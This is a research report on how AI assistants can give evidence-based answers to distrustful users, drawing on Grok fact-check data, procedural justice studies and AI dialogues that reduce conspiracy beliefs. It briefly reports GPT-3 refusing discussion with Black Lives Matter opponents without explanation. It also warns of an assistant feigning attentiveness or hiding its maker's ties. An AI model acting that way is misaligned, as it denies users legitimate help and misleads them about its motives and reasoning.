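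The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from X, where users can tag Grok or another chatbot, Perplexity, under a post and ask whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted about 1.67 million such requests in English between February and September 2025. "@grok is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*. *Fact-check?* (2026), a later paper on the same practice, notes that some people tag the bot to mock whoever wrote the post, not to find out whether it is true.

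Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both chatbots were available on X, so the platform's overall political makeup cannot explain the difference.

Both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, so if Republicans came to Grok for a friendlier verdict, many did not get one. When the two checked the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called a claim true that the other called false. *Fact-check?* reports that on 188 posts that professionals had also checked, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). Grok stayed popular among Republicans despite these unwelcome verdicts, but the counts do not show whether the users who received them kept asking.

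A chatbot's name can influence how people respond to its fact-checks. *@Grok Is This True?* also includes an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which the chatbots' fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew that Grok had written them. Perplexity's name produced no such split. This resembles the Leiden result, except that these participants already had their own ideas about the brand.

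Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 8% of US adults use Grok, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini and 6% for Claude. Good national figures on how many people in each party use or trust Grok are hard to find. In Britain, where Grok's controversies have had wide coverage, YouGov's *Have Grok's controversies left it trailing behind other AI brands* gives it a public impression score of −22.4, compared with an average of −1.2 for AI companies.

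Republicans have not abandoned ChatGPT, though many have heard that it is biased against them. *From I've Heard of That to I Use It*, a survey by the market research firm EMI Research Solutions, found that 56% of Republicans had used it recently, compared with 51% of Democrats. One commercial survey is weak evidence for the five-point difference, but it shows no sign of a boycott.

Republicans see more slant in AI assistants' answers than Democrats do, but they currently think better of AI companies. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas the parties had hardly differed two years earlier. In a Harris poll reported by Axios (2026), 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. According to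 The Harris Poll (2026), Democrats' doubts seem to be driven by worries about jobs and the power of a few companies.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes several openly political chatbots that have appeared on conservative social media sites, with uneven performance. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention "QuitGPT", a campaign by users on the left that urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, though its complaint is about political donations by AI companies and their executives.

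### Do users leave because of consensus answers?

There appears to be no published evidence on whether users abandon an assistant, or switch to another, because it gave them the scientific consensus. The closest findings don't test this directly. The Leiden participants reported what they intended to do, not what they did, and the subject was economics. The Republicans who expressed more interest in neutral models had been reading about the death penalty and similar disputes. The requests on X show which chatbot people consulted, but not what they had used before or why they stopped using it.

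Companies could test how citing agencies affects continued use by randomly varying whether an assistant supports an answer about vaccines with the names of agencies or with a description of the studies. Their own records would then show how many users come back within a month, and with what kinds of question. The counts would need some interpretation, because a parent who never returns may have left in disgust or may only have had one question.

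## What procedural justice theory says about fair treatment

People often accept a decision that goes against them if they think the authority reached it fairly. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s in courts, police stops, workplaces and tax offices. They use the term "procedural justice" for how fairly people think an authority treated them and reached its decision, apart from the outcome. The research is relevant to AI assistants because an accurate assistant has to tell some users things they don't want to hear.

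In the 1980s, New Jersey's courts had a backlog of lawsuits over car accidents. To save time, officials began sending cases worth up to $15,000 to a short, informal hearing before an arbitrator. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reports that the cases took longer. The share that ended in a private settlement fell from 92% to 45% once hearings were available. The litigants' most common motive was to tell their side of the story, which both plaintiffs and defendants rated as more important than winning or saving money.

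### From control over evidence to standing in a group

Research on procedural justice began with John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor. They distinguished decision control (a say in the outcome) from process control (a say in what evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears). People who bargain with each other keep both. In an American trial, the two sides give up the decision to a judge or jury but still control the evidence through their lawyers. In an inquisitorial system, a neutral official gathers the evidence and decides the case.

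Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine various conflicts and ways of resolving them, leaving out words such as "judge" and "lawyer". A strong majority thought the fairest method was the one that gave each side an advocate. Later studies found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts, though it weakens in some circumstances, such as when a fight would damage a continuing relationship. Thibaut and Walker's explanation was that people want to present their own evidence because they expect this to produce a fairer result.

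Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in the 1980s that people also care about process because they learn where they stand in a group from how its authorities treat them. In this relational account, a judge who listens to a litigant shows that the litigant matters, even if the verdict stays the same.

In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler and Mentovich (2023) describe an experiment that supports this account. An experimenter was disrespectful to students at the University of California, Berkeley, while wearing a sweater from either Berkeley or its rival, Stanford. The students' self-esteem fell only when the experimenter wore the Berkeley sweater, because an outsider's rudeness had no bearing on their standing at Berkeley.

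Both accounts predict that the parent in the example will want to be heard. On Thibaut and Walker's account, the parent wants to influence the answer by telling the story of the nephew who stopped talking. On Lind and Tyler's, the parent also wants the assistant to treat the worry as worth answering.

### Four parts of fair treatment

Researchers who follow Lind and Tyler usually divide fair treatment into voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, measured all four in a 2012 survey of 1,603 US adults. Respondents rated how often the courts behaved in certain ways, from "never" to "always" on a four-point scale.

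| Part | What it means | Example of what the survey asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | People can explain their situation before the authority decides | Whether courts let people tell their side first |
| Neutrality | The authority applies the same rules to everyone, relies on facts and explains its reasoning | Whether courts follow the law and not personal opinions |
| Respect | The authority is polite and recognises people's dignity and rights | Whether courts treat people with dignity |
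| Trustworthy motives | The authority sincerely tries to do right by people | Whether courts try to do what is best for those they deal with |

The survey measured legitimacy by asking whether people felt obliged to obey the courts, had confidence in them and thought judges shared their values. Fair procedure predicted legitimacy best, followed by the belief that courts reach accurate verdicts. Views on sentencing mattered much less. All four parts of fair treatment contributed, but respect and trustworthy motives had the strongest influence.

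Most of the link between fair procedure and legitimacy did not depend on people expecting fair procedures to produce accurate verdicts, though part of it did. Only 9% of respondents had been to court in the previous two years, so the survey mainly measured the courts' reputation. Respondents also tended to give the four parts similar ratings. Users who dislike an assistant may likewise give it low ratings on everything, making it hard to tell from a survey what the assistant did wrong.

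Studies of people with a real case at stake give similar results. Lind and colleagues followed litigants in federal courts in nine states who could accept an arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. MacCoun reports that the decision to accept was more strongly associated with how fair the procedure had seemed than with the size of the award (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20). With award size held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness went with a rise of 0.47 standard deviations in acceptance.

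In a study of Californians' encounters with police and courts, the coefficients for accepting the outcome were 0.46 for the authority's trustworthiness, 0.32 for fair treatment and only 0.09 for the fairness of the outcome. But for actual compliance, they were 0.12, 0.06 and 0.07. A parent might similarly accept an assistant's answer about a vaccine and still cancel the appointment.

Tyler also interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police, the courts and their own behaviour, and questioned 804 of them again a year later. People's earlier views of how fair the authorities were turned out to be a better predictor of their later obedience to the law than their earlier obedience was of their later views. The interviews also exposed a problem with self-reports, since all 1,575 people said in the first round that they had never taken inexpensive items from a shop without paying. Tyler and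 Mentovich explain that the second round produced more varied answers by offering finer choices near "never", such as "almost never". Ratings of an AI assistant could likewise need finer choices near the top score if most users choose it out of politeness.

### What each part could mean for an assistant

Researchers developed the theory for judges, police officers and managers. This report applies it to AI assistants, and no published experiment appears to have tested all four parts together on distrustful users.

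To give the parent a voice, an assistant would ask what started the worry and then answer the reasons the parent gives. Answering matters as much as asking, because people also judge whether an authority took their input into account. A parent who explained the worry and then received the standard paragraph would have good reason to feel cheated. If the parent describes the nephew, the assistant could explain that signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children receive the MMR vaccine, so some children will show them soon after the injection even if the vaccine has no effect on autism. It could then describe how researchers checked this by comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated children, and say that it cannot know what happened in the nephew's case.

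Neutrality would mean applying one standard of evidence to all sides. If an assistant dismisses a paper linking vaccines to autism because it followed only a dozen children, the assistant should not rely on an equally small study that found no link. If it mentions that a critic of vaccines earns money from lawsuits, it should also mention when a manufacturer funded a study that favours its vaccine.

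Neutrality doesn't require giving each side equal space. In one of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, opposing advocates made the weaker side's case look stronger than the full set of facts justified, while a neutral investigator presented an accurate mix of the facts. An assistant that presented a debate over whether vaccines cause autism would probably mislead the parent in the same way.

The assistant shows respect mostly through its wording. It should not guess at the parent's politics, treat the question as a symptom of misinformation, or explain what a study is to someone who has just cited one. Psychologists have identified phrasings that show a speaker has considered an opposing view without giving way to it. They call this conversational receptiveness.

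Trustworthy motives are probably the hardest part for an assistant to demonstrate. A judge can show concern by listening patiently and explaining a ruling. An assistant can produce sympathetic sentences without effort, and a suspicious user knows that a company profits when people keep using it. Being open about its aims and maker would give the user more information for judging its motives. The assistant could say which company built it, that it learned from text in which health agencies feature heavily, and that it is describing the studies so that the parent can check them. It would also have to avoid half-truths, such as presenting itself as unconnected to government health agencies if its maker sells models to them.

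Researchers could adapt the court survey by asking users whether the assistant let them explain their reasons, answered those reasons, held both sides to the same standard, treated them with respect and was open about its purpose. They would still need to measure belief and return visits separately.

### How an assistant differs from a court

The losing side in a court case has to comply with the decision, so Tyler and Sevier's measure of legitimacy includes the view that people should do what judges say even when they disagree. An assistant cannot oblige anyone to believe it, and users would be unwise to believe a claim merely because the assistant was courteous. Fair treatment can at most make users willing to consider the assistant's evidence.

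Voice also has a different role than it does in court, where a witness's testimony may change the verdict. Nothing the parent says can change whether vaccines cause autism, but the parent's account can change which studies are relevant and may reveal that the assistant misunderstood the question or made a mistake. The assistant should be clear about this, because asking for the parent's reasons as if they could alter the facts would be a sham consultation.

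In 1978, Thibaut and Walker argued that purely scientific disputes, where the aim is to find the truth, should go to a neutral investigator, while legal cases, where the aim is justice between the parties, should go to an adversarial trial. According to Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, they were writing after a decade of proposals for a "science court" that would settle factual questions free of political pressure.

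Sevier's experiments partly support them. Members of the public saw some legal cases, such as murders with an unknown culprit, as far more about truth than justice. They associated the investigator's method with factual accuracy, and a third experiment suggested that people more readily accept a tribunal and its decision when its method suits the kind of dispute. For a question about vaccines and autism, this would favour an assistant that investigates carefully over one that presents a debate, though Sevier studied legal disputes. MacCoun doubts that disputes about truth can be separated from conflicts of interest in practice. For example, the parent may well ask next whether to have the child vaccinated, which is not a purely factual question.

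Doctors are a closer comparison to AI assistants than judges are, since patients can refuse their advice. Tyler and Mentovich describe interviews in which patients who thought their doctor had treated them fairly were more likely to accept the doctor's recommendations and to believe that the doctor had a competent treatment plan. They were also less likely to want a different doctor, and staying with a doctor resembles a user's decision to return to an assistant. However, patients who already liked their doctor may have answered every question more favorably, so the interviews do not establish that fair treatment made them want to stay.

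### How people judge the fairness of research

A distrustful user judges the researchers' procedures as well as the assistant's. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) tested what makes research seem fair before it has produced results.

Researchers told 526 Americans about a proposed study of the health effects of small amounts of trans fats in food. Its partners were some combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the CDC and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-governmental organisation. Participants rated the partnership's fairness on seven statements, such as whether it would hide inconvenient findings or listen to different views. Three more statements measured legitimacy, including whether participants would base decisions about their diet on the results.

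Including Kellogg's in the research partnership lowered perceived fairness by 0.92 points on a seven-point scale, and including the Union of Concerned Scientists raised it by 0.41. Including the university or the CDC made no clear difference. People who thought the partnership was less fair also saw its research as less legitimate. The pattern was similar in a second experiment, which had 627 participants and used a study of genetically modified grains. There, Kellogg's lowered perceived fairness by 0.73 points and the Union of Concerned Scientists raised it by 0.27.

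In a third experiment, participants explained their views in their own words. Of those who read about a partnership with Kellogg's, 69% called the company a problematic partner, and 30% thought the other partners might keep it in check.

Participants were judging who would do the research, not reacting to an unwelcome finding, because there were no findings yet. That supports having an assistant disclose who ran and paid for a study, even when the answer is awkward. Adding a respected university or agency did not reliably improve the partnership's reputation, which is another reason not to expect much from adding official names to an answer.

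The results also suggest that openness could lower users' opinion of an assistant's fairness by reminding them that it is a company's product, just as the mention of Kellogg's lowered opinions in the study. But a suspicious user may already have the company in mind, and would think worse of an assistant that seemed to be hiding it. Besley and colleagues didn't study assistants, and they recruited members of the public without selecting people who distrust scientists.

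### Whether people feel heard by an AI

People may doubt that a machine can listen. Researchers at the University of Southern California reported in 2024 that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than replies written by other people, but the effect weakened when participants learned that the reply came from an AI. Users of ChatGPT or Claude always know they are talking to an AI, so experiments that hide the source probably overstate how well an assistant can make someone feel heard. The participants were also describing their own difficulties, so the study didn't test whether people feel heard when an AI tells them they are wrong about vaccines.

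An older study covers disagreement directly. Between December 2021 and February 2022, before ChatGPT launched, researchers audited how GPT-3 talked with different groups of people about climate change and the Black Lives Matter movement. They analysed conversations with 3,290 online participants, who each discussed one randomly assigned topic for at least six rounds and answered questions about it before and afterwards.

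On five-point scales, the quarter of participants who least accepted the facts of climate change were 0.42 points less satisfied than the rest, 0.61 points less keen to continue the conversation and 0.69 points less willing to recommend the chatbot. Yet their attitudes moved 0.20 points further towards the scientific consensus than other participants' did.

GPT-3 was more likely to offer the doubters links to outside sources, but it also used more negative language with them. The researchers acknowledge that this negativity may partly have reflected the doubters' own language.

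In this audit, the group whose beliefs moved most was the least inclined to come back. Some of that movement may not have come from the conversations, because people with unusually low scores on one questionnaire tend to score closer to the average on the next, whatever happens in between. Everyone in the audit talked with GPT-3, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the 0.20 points came from this tendency. The questions about the experience did not cover whether GPT-3 had been fair.

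Opponents of Black Lives Matter gave the chatbot even lower ratings, and they rated their wish to continue 0.91 points lower than other participants did. On this topic, GPT-3 tended to state a preference to opponents without justifying it. In one reply it declined to discuss the matter on the grounds that "we truly disagree". The theory predicts that people will resent an unexplained verdict, but the topics differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test this.

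GPT-3 was far less capable than current assistants, so the audit is best read as evidence of how an early model behaved. No published study appears to have repeated it with a current model. A good repeat would add a control group that discusses an unrelated topic, ask participants about fair treatment, and record who returns.

### When the answer outweighs the process

Critics of the theory argue that people care much more about getting the outcome they want than about how an authority reached it. A set of 28 Swedish experiments, published in 2019, supports them. In most, participants read about a public decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in schools. The researchers varied what was decided and how, for instance by referendum or by expert officials. In some experiments, they gave school classes money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a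 celebration.

Whether participants got the decision they wanted affected their acceptance of it about twice as much as the procedure did. Losing also often led people to rate the same procedure as less fair than winners did. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* likewise reports two survey experiments in which people found a decision much more acceptable when it went in their favour.

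A parent who hoped for a different answer may therefore think an even-handed "No" is biased. A company that compares fairness ratings would need to compare only replies that reach the same conclusion, to avoid rewarding sycophancy.

The Swedish experiments dealt with decisions that affect whole groups, and mostly varied who made the decision rather than how politely or attentively participants were treated, so they may apply less to a conversation between one user and an assistant. When the evidence has settled the answer, an accurate assistant can only improve how it gives that answer. MacCoun cites a review of 45 studies in which fair procedure typically had a stronger effect when people were unhappy with the outcome, as the parent is.

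Strong moral convictions can limit the effect of fair treatment. In one experiment, participants who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent considered a conviction unfair regardless of how fair the trial had been. A parent who is certain that a vaccine injured their nephew may react similarly when an AI assistant answers "No."

Other experiments found that having a voice matters less when people already know whether an authority is trustworthy, or when they learn the outcome before the procedure. A user who is still unsure about ChatGPT may therefore notice how fairly it behaves much more than one who decided long ago that it is a mouthpiece. If a developer responded to the finding about order by having an assistant hold back its conclusion until the end of a long reply, the assistant would be evasive towards someone who asked a yes-or-no question. It can instead answer first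 and explain its reasoning immediately afterwards.

### Fair treatment as a cause

Much of the evidence, including the national survey of attitudes to the courts, is correlational, so it can't show whether perceived fairness increases legitimacy or the reverse. People may describe the courts' procedures as fair because they already regard the courts as legitimate. The political scientist James Gibson made this argument in 1989, after finding that perceived fairness had almost no direct link with accepting decisions once he controlled for legitimacy. Tyler and a colleague replied that their theory predicts this result, because fairness increases legitimacy, which then increases acceptance.

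MacCoun concludes that the influence almost certainly runs in both directions. Laboratory experiments have shown that changing a procedure can change how people judge it and what they intend to do. Repeated surveys of the same people, such as Tyler's in Chicago, add some support from outside the laboratory.

Assistants are easier to test than courts. A company could randomly assign users to two groups and give both the same conclusion and studies, but have the assistant first ask for and answer the users' reasons in only one group. Any difference in perceived fairness between the groups would be due to that step.

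### Good manners without substance

Authorities can also use the signs of fair treatment to win agreement without giving people any real influence. MacCoun describes an American lawsuit in which the lawyers for both sides had worked out a settlement, but the plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. After she told her story, she agreed to the settlement, though nothing she said had changed it.

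An assistant could ask thousands of people a day what worries them, thank them for sharing it, and then repeat an agency's statement in a warmer tone. This would work equally well if the statement were false, so high fairness ratings cannot establish that an assistant deserves them. Warmth may also do little to change beliefs, since experiments on AI dialogues about conspiracy theories suggest that building rapport adds little to their effect.

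MacCoun proposes comparing what people believe about a procedure with how it works. To apply this to an AI assistant, testers could play a distrustful user who raises several objections, some valid and some mistaken. An assistant that takes objections into account would concede the valid ones and change its answer, while one that only sounds attentive would respond to all of them in the same way. Testers could also check whether the assistant describes a study accurately.

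### Shared identity

In *Principles and Pragmatics for Building Trust in Authority*, a commentary on the pandemic, Reicher (2025) argues that trust depends on shared identity. People trust those they regard as part of "we" because they assume that members of their own group want what is good for it, and they even tolerate more criticism from them. He counts procedural justice as one way for authorities to build a shared identity, so his account is only partly an alternative to Lind and Tyler's.

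The emphasis on identity matters because many distrustful users see health agencies, and perhaps AI companies, as belonging to another group. Tyler and Mentovich accept that fair treatment may have a weaker effect, or none, on people who do not feel they share a group with the authority. In one study they cite, American and Japanese participants cared more about fair procedure when negotiating with people from their own culture than with outsiders.

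Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008), in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, argue from two experiments that expectations of bias play a key role in how people respond to an authority from another group. If that is right, an assistant could influence how a user responds by giving them evidence about bias, even though it cannot join the user's group. It could, for instance, point out when studies do not support a health agency's claim.

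Fair treatment can still be useful when it comes from an outsider. Tyler and Mentovich cite an Australian study in which fair treatment by the police influenced compliance with COVID-19 rules even among the most defiant members of the public. In the Leiden experiment, ChatGPT remained persuasive even after people read that it was on the other political side.

An assistant cannot honestly say "we parents" to create a shared identity, but it can mention a goal it has good reason to think a parent holds, such as keeping the child healthy. Reicher also advises authorities to work through people a community already trusts. If the parent would rather hear the answer from a cousin who is a nurse, the assistant could list studies and questions to take to her.

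## How specific evidence changes conspiracy beliefs in dialogue with AI

People who believe a conspiracy theory often become less sure of it when an AI answers their own reasons with specific evidence. Researchers have tested these evidence dialogues on thousands of people since 2024. Conspiracy theories explain events as secret plots by powerful people, so believers usually doubt some official account. This makes believers a useful comparison for distrustful users, although someone who thinks the government is hiding aliens may trust vaccine researchers completely.

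Many psychologists had expected evidence to do little to change conspiracy beliefs. According to the leading theories, people hold these beliefs to meet a need for certainty, control or a sense of being special, and they ignore whatever contradicts them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too general. Believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them, and two believers may have different reasons for the same belief, so a standard rebuttal can easily miss the reason that convinced a particular person.

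### From the participant's own account to the second rating

Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran two main experiments with American adults, using GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. The procedure had six steps:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and the evidence or experiences that had convinced them.
2. The AI condensed this account into a short statement.
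3. Participants rated their confidence in the statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who gave a rating below 50 or had not named a conspiracy theory.
4. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss either their theory or an unrelated topic. Everyone knew that they were talking to an AI.
5. For those discussing their theory, the AI received their account and rating, with instructions to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average.
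6. Participants rated the same statement again.

In these experiments, the AI had the participant's reasons before it wrote its first reply, whereas the assistant in the example of the parent answered before the parent had explained why they were worried.

Among 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory, discussing it with an AI lowered belief by about 20%. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. Most people still leaned towards their theory afterwards, but in the first experiment 27.4% of those who had discussed it with the AI ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

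The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the conversation ended. About 14% did not respond. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would be 12.7 points.

Belief fell less, by about 6 points, among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. Of the other traits the researchers examined together, only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions were consistently associated with larger effects. People who distrust institutions therefore probably changed their beliefs less than average. Their belief probably still fell, since the researchers estimated a drop of at least 6.6 points in every subgroup they identified.

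### Removing one ingredient at a time

An evidence dialogue with an AI differs from a leaflet in more than its evidence. The AI is polite, seems neutral, writes at length and responds to the user. *Just the Facts* reports two experiments, with 2,193 participants in total, that altered or removed these features one at a time. The first used GPT-4 and the second GPT-5.2.

| Experiment | Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
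|---|---|---|---|
| First | Standard dialogue | Nothing | 10.9 |
| First | Informing | Told the AI to describe the evidence instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| First | Disclosed aim | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Debate | Told participants that they and the AI would each try to persuade the other | 11.9 |
| First | Short replies | Told the AI to be as brief as it could while still persuading | 13.8 |
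| First | General statement | Left participants' own evidence out of the statement they rated | 13.3 |
| First | Early rating | Asked for the first rating before participants explained their evidence | 10.3 |
| First | No facts | Barred the AI from using evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard dialogue | Nothing | 14.6 |
| Second | One message | Replaced the conversation with a single tailored message | 11.8 |
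| Second | Unrelated topic | Had the AI discuss pets, firefighters or medical care | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the version without facts differed detectably from the standard dialogue. The AI still told those participants that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, comparisons and sympathy. It told someone who believed the Illuminati run the world that doing so would be like organising a potluck for thousands of guests. It asked someone who blamed the US government for the September 11 attacks to imagine the grief of the victims' families. These conversations averaged fewer than one specific factual claim, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

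Removing facts may have weakened the AI's effect on belief even more than the table suggests. In the second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who never discussed their theory, so part of the 3.8-point fall probably had nothing to do with what the AI wrote.

In the version without facts, the AI was also told not to use logic, critical thinking or alternative explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of evidence from that of reasoning. An analysis of individual claims suggests that arguments matter. Belief fell further when a larger share of the AI's claims were logical inferences, for example that faking the Moon landings would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. It fell less when a larger share were moral or political judgements. The share of specific facts made no clear difference. The researchers didn't assign these shares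 at random, so these results are weaker evidence than the comparisons in the table.

The informing version comes closest to what an honest assistant should do. In most of the other versions, the researchers told the AI to argue against whatever theory the participant named. An AI model that later checked the participants' beliefs rated between 70% and 73% of them false or mostly false, and about one in ten plausible or mostly true. A distrustful user could fairly object to an AI instructed to reach a particular verdict. In the informing version, the AI had to explain which claims were true or false and what followed from them, and belief fell about as much as in the other versions.

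The short replies contained about half as many words as the standard ones and a third fewer factual claims. The AI shortened them mostly by leaving out efforts to build rapport, and it kept nearly all of its emphasis on evidence.

A single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. This matters for assistants because a user who dislikes the first reply may not read a second. But the message responded to reasons the participant had already written down. Someone who types "Do vaccines cause autism?" has given no reasons, so an assistant would have to guess the likely ones or ask.

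Results also varied by topic. Among participants who argued with the AI over evidence, average belief fell for 16 of the 18 theories the researchers identified. One exception was the belief that COVID-19 vaccines cause widespread serious side effects, which rose by 5.6 points. Only 14 people held that belief, so the rise may well be due to chance. However, other researchers have also found weaker results for AI dialogue on vaccines and climate change.

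### What the comparisons could have missed

Finding no detectable difference in the first experiment is weak evidence that none existed, because each altered version had only 127 to 164 participants. With groups that size, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half the effect of the standard dialogue. They would probably have missed a change that reduced the effect by a quarter.

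The plausible range excludes a loss of more than half the effect for informing, debate, short replies and both changes to the ratings, but not for disclosing the AI's aim. Disclosure reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5.

The second experiment had larger groups and could reliably detect a difference of about 4.6 points between the single message and the full conversation. The conversation was probably somewhat better, by an estimated 2.8 points.

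### Disclosing an aim and naming a political side

Participants in the disclosure version read that the AI "will attempt to persuade you" that their belief was untrue, and their beliefs changed almost as much as everyone else's. In the Leiden experiment, by contrast, a strong warning that ChatGPT was on the other political side reduced persuasion by 28%.

The two results may not conflict. A 28% loss in the standard dialogue would be about 3 points, which is well within the plausible range for disclosure's effect and too small for the experiment to detect reliably. Even in the disclosure version, the instructions also told participants that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", which may have weakened the warning's effect.

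If a partisan cue really does more damage, this may be because it gives people a reason to expect dishonesty. People who learn that an AI will argue against their theory have learned little that its first reply wouldn't reveal, and they may still expect it to report the evidence accurately. But if they learn that it favours the other party, they have reason to suspect a motive behind every fact it selects. The debate version fits this explanation, because presenting the conversation as a contest did no detectable harm when neither side stood for a political group. The Leiden warning also changed how people judged the speaker, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found that those who had read it rated ChatGPT 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. This explanation is conjecture, since nobody appears to have tested the two kinds of cue in the same experiment.

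An assistant could therefore tell the parent that it will explain why the evidence points to "No", though this may make the explanation slightly less persuasive.

### People with little trust in AI

Conversations with AI still lower conspiracy beliefs among people with less trust in AI, but by a smaller amount. *Just the Facts* combines three experiments with 2,594 participants, who rated beforehand how much they agreed that they generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT. For people with average trust, the conversation lowered belief by 14.1 points more than an unrelated chat did. The difference was 10.7 points for people one standard deviation below the average and 17.4 points for people one standard deviation above it.

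These participants rated a technology, whereas the parent distrusts health agencies. The 2024 experiment's finding about institutional trust is closer to the parent's case, but it is less precise because only one of the two experiments measured institutional trust.

How strong people found earlier counterarguments may matter too. Participants who thought the counterarguments they had heard before were weak shifted their beliefs less (9.4 points compared with 16.4, for people one standard deviation above and below the average). Having heard many counterarguments made no clear difference. A parent who has heard only "experts agree" might well rate the case for vaccines as weak, but people could also rate counterarguments as weak because their own belief is closer to the truth.

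### Complaints about bias and missing sources

After the first experiment, the researchers asked participants to explain the result in their own words. Those whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts, logic and answers to their own points. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness.

People whose belief had not fallen gave more varied answers. Some wrote that the AI had misunderstood their argument, repeated itself or felt like a textbook. One had "zero trust in AI". Others complained that the AI gave no sources ("I wanted their sources", one wrote), and often added that it was biased towards an "official story".

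People who have just resisted an argument may look for a respectable reason afterwards, so these comments don't show what would have changed their minds. But the combined complaint closely resembles the parent's objection to the assistant's first reply. An assistant could address it by showing where each fact comes from, without softening its answer.

### Why citing experts seemed to help

The researchers had an AI model rate the first message in each conversation for 16 persuasive strategies, which they then combined into five groups. Each standard deviation increase in factual rebuttal was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief, and each increase in the use of sources and experts with a further 3.2-point fall. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy made little or no difference. The result for sources and experts appears to contradict the evidence that appeals to authority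 carry little weight with people who distrust experts.

The "sources and experts" group included citing reliable sources, pointing out that experts agree, and suggesting further reading. Messages that scored highly on it also tended to contain a larger share of specific facts, even within the same version of the experiment (a correlation of 0.44). For example, the AI told one participant that, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the steel in the World Trade Center reached temperatures of up to 1,000°C. This cites an authority, but it also gives evidence about whether fire could have weakened the towers, which simply saying that the Institute disagreed would not have done.

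The topic could also explain the association. An AI can cite more sources against a theory that investigators have examined thoroughly, and that scrutiny may make the theory easier to refute. The analysis averaged over all participants, including many who trust scientists and might reasonably find an expert's name persuasive. It did not examine whether sources helped people with little trust in institutions.

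The finding is therefore compatible with the failure of appeals to consensus alone. It supports naming the source of a particular result so that readers can look it up.

### A verdict without evidence

An experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories tested more directly the effect of telling people they are wrong without explaining why. Such theories are centuries old and often tied to prejudice, so facts seem unlikely to correct them. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report on the Anti-Defamation League's website, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 US adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories. Some discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to refute it, while others discussed working from home. A third group only read that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy.

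The evidence dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the chat about working from home, close to the results for other conspiracy theories, and by 9.3 points compared with the bare verdict. The verdict alone therefore lowered belief by only about 4 points, much like the version without facts in *Just the Facts*. This suggests that little of the effect comes from people learning that others disapprove of their view. The comparison did not test expert authority, because the verdict condemned the belief without citing scientific consensus.

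Participants' reasons for believing a theory varied widely. For each of the six theories, between 31% and 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one participant. A leaflet that answered the ten most common claims would have missed much of what participants found convincing.

About a month later, 896 participants answered the questions again. By the researchers' measure, about 49% of the original change remained. Average belief in the dialogue group had first fallen from 82.3 to 67.4, then risen only slightly, to 70.3. Much of the apparent decay came from belief also falling in the control group.

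The conversation worked less well for people with the strongest antisemitic beliefs. It did not change how favourably participants overall viewed Jews, but it raised ratings by 7.3 points out of 100 among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view. Rabb and colleagues warn that some people may see a debunking chatbot as part of the conspiracy, which could strengthen the belief it is meant to correct. They suggest being open about the model's goals and instructions.

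### Whether it matters that the speaker is an AI

The AI might persuade people partly because they think a machine is impartial. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 participants. All of them talked with GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a more human style.

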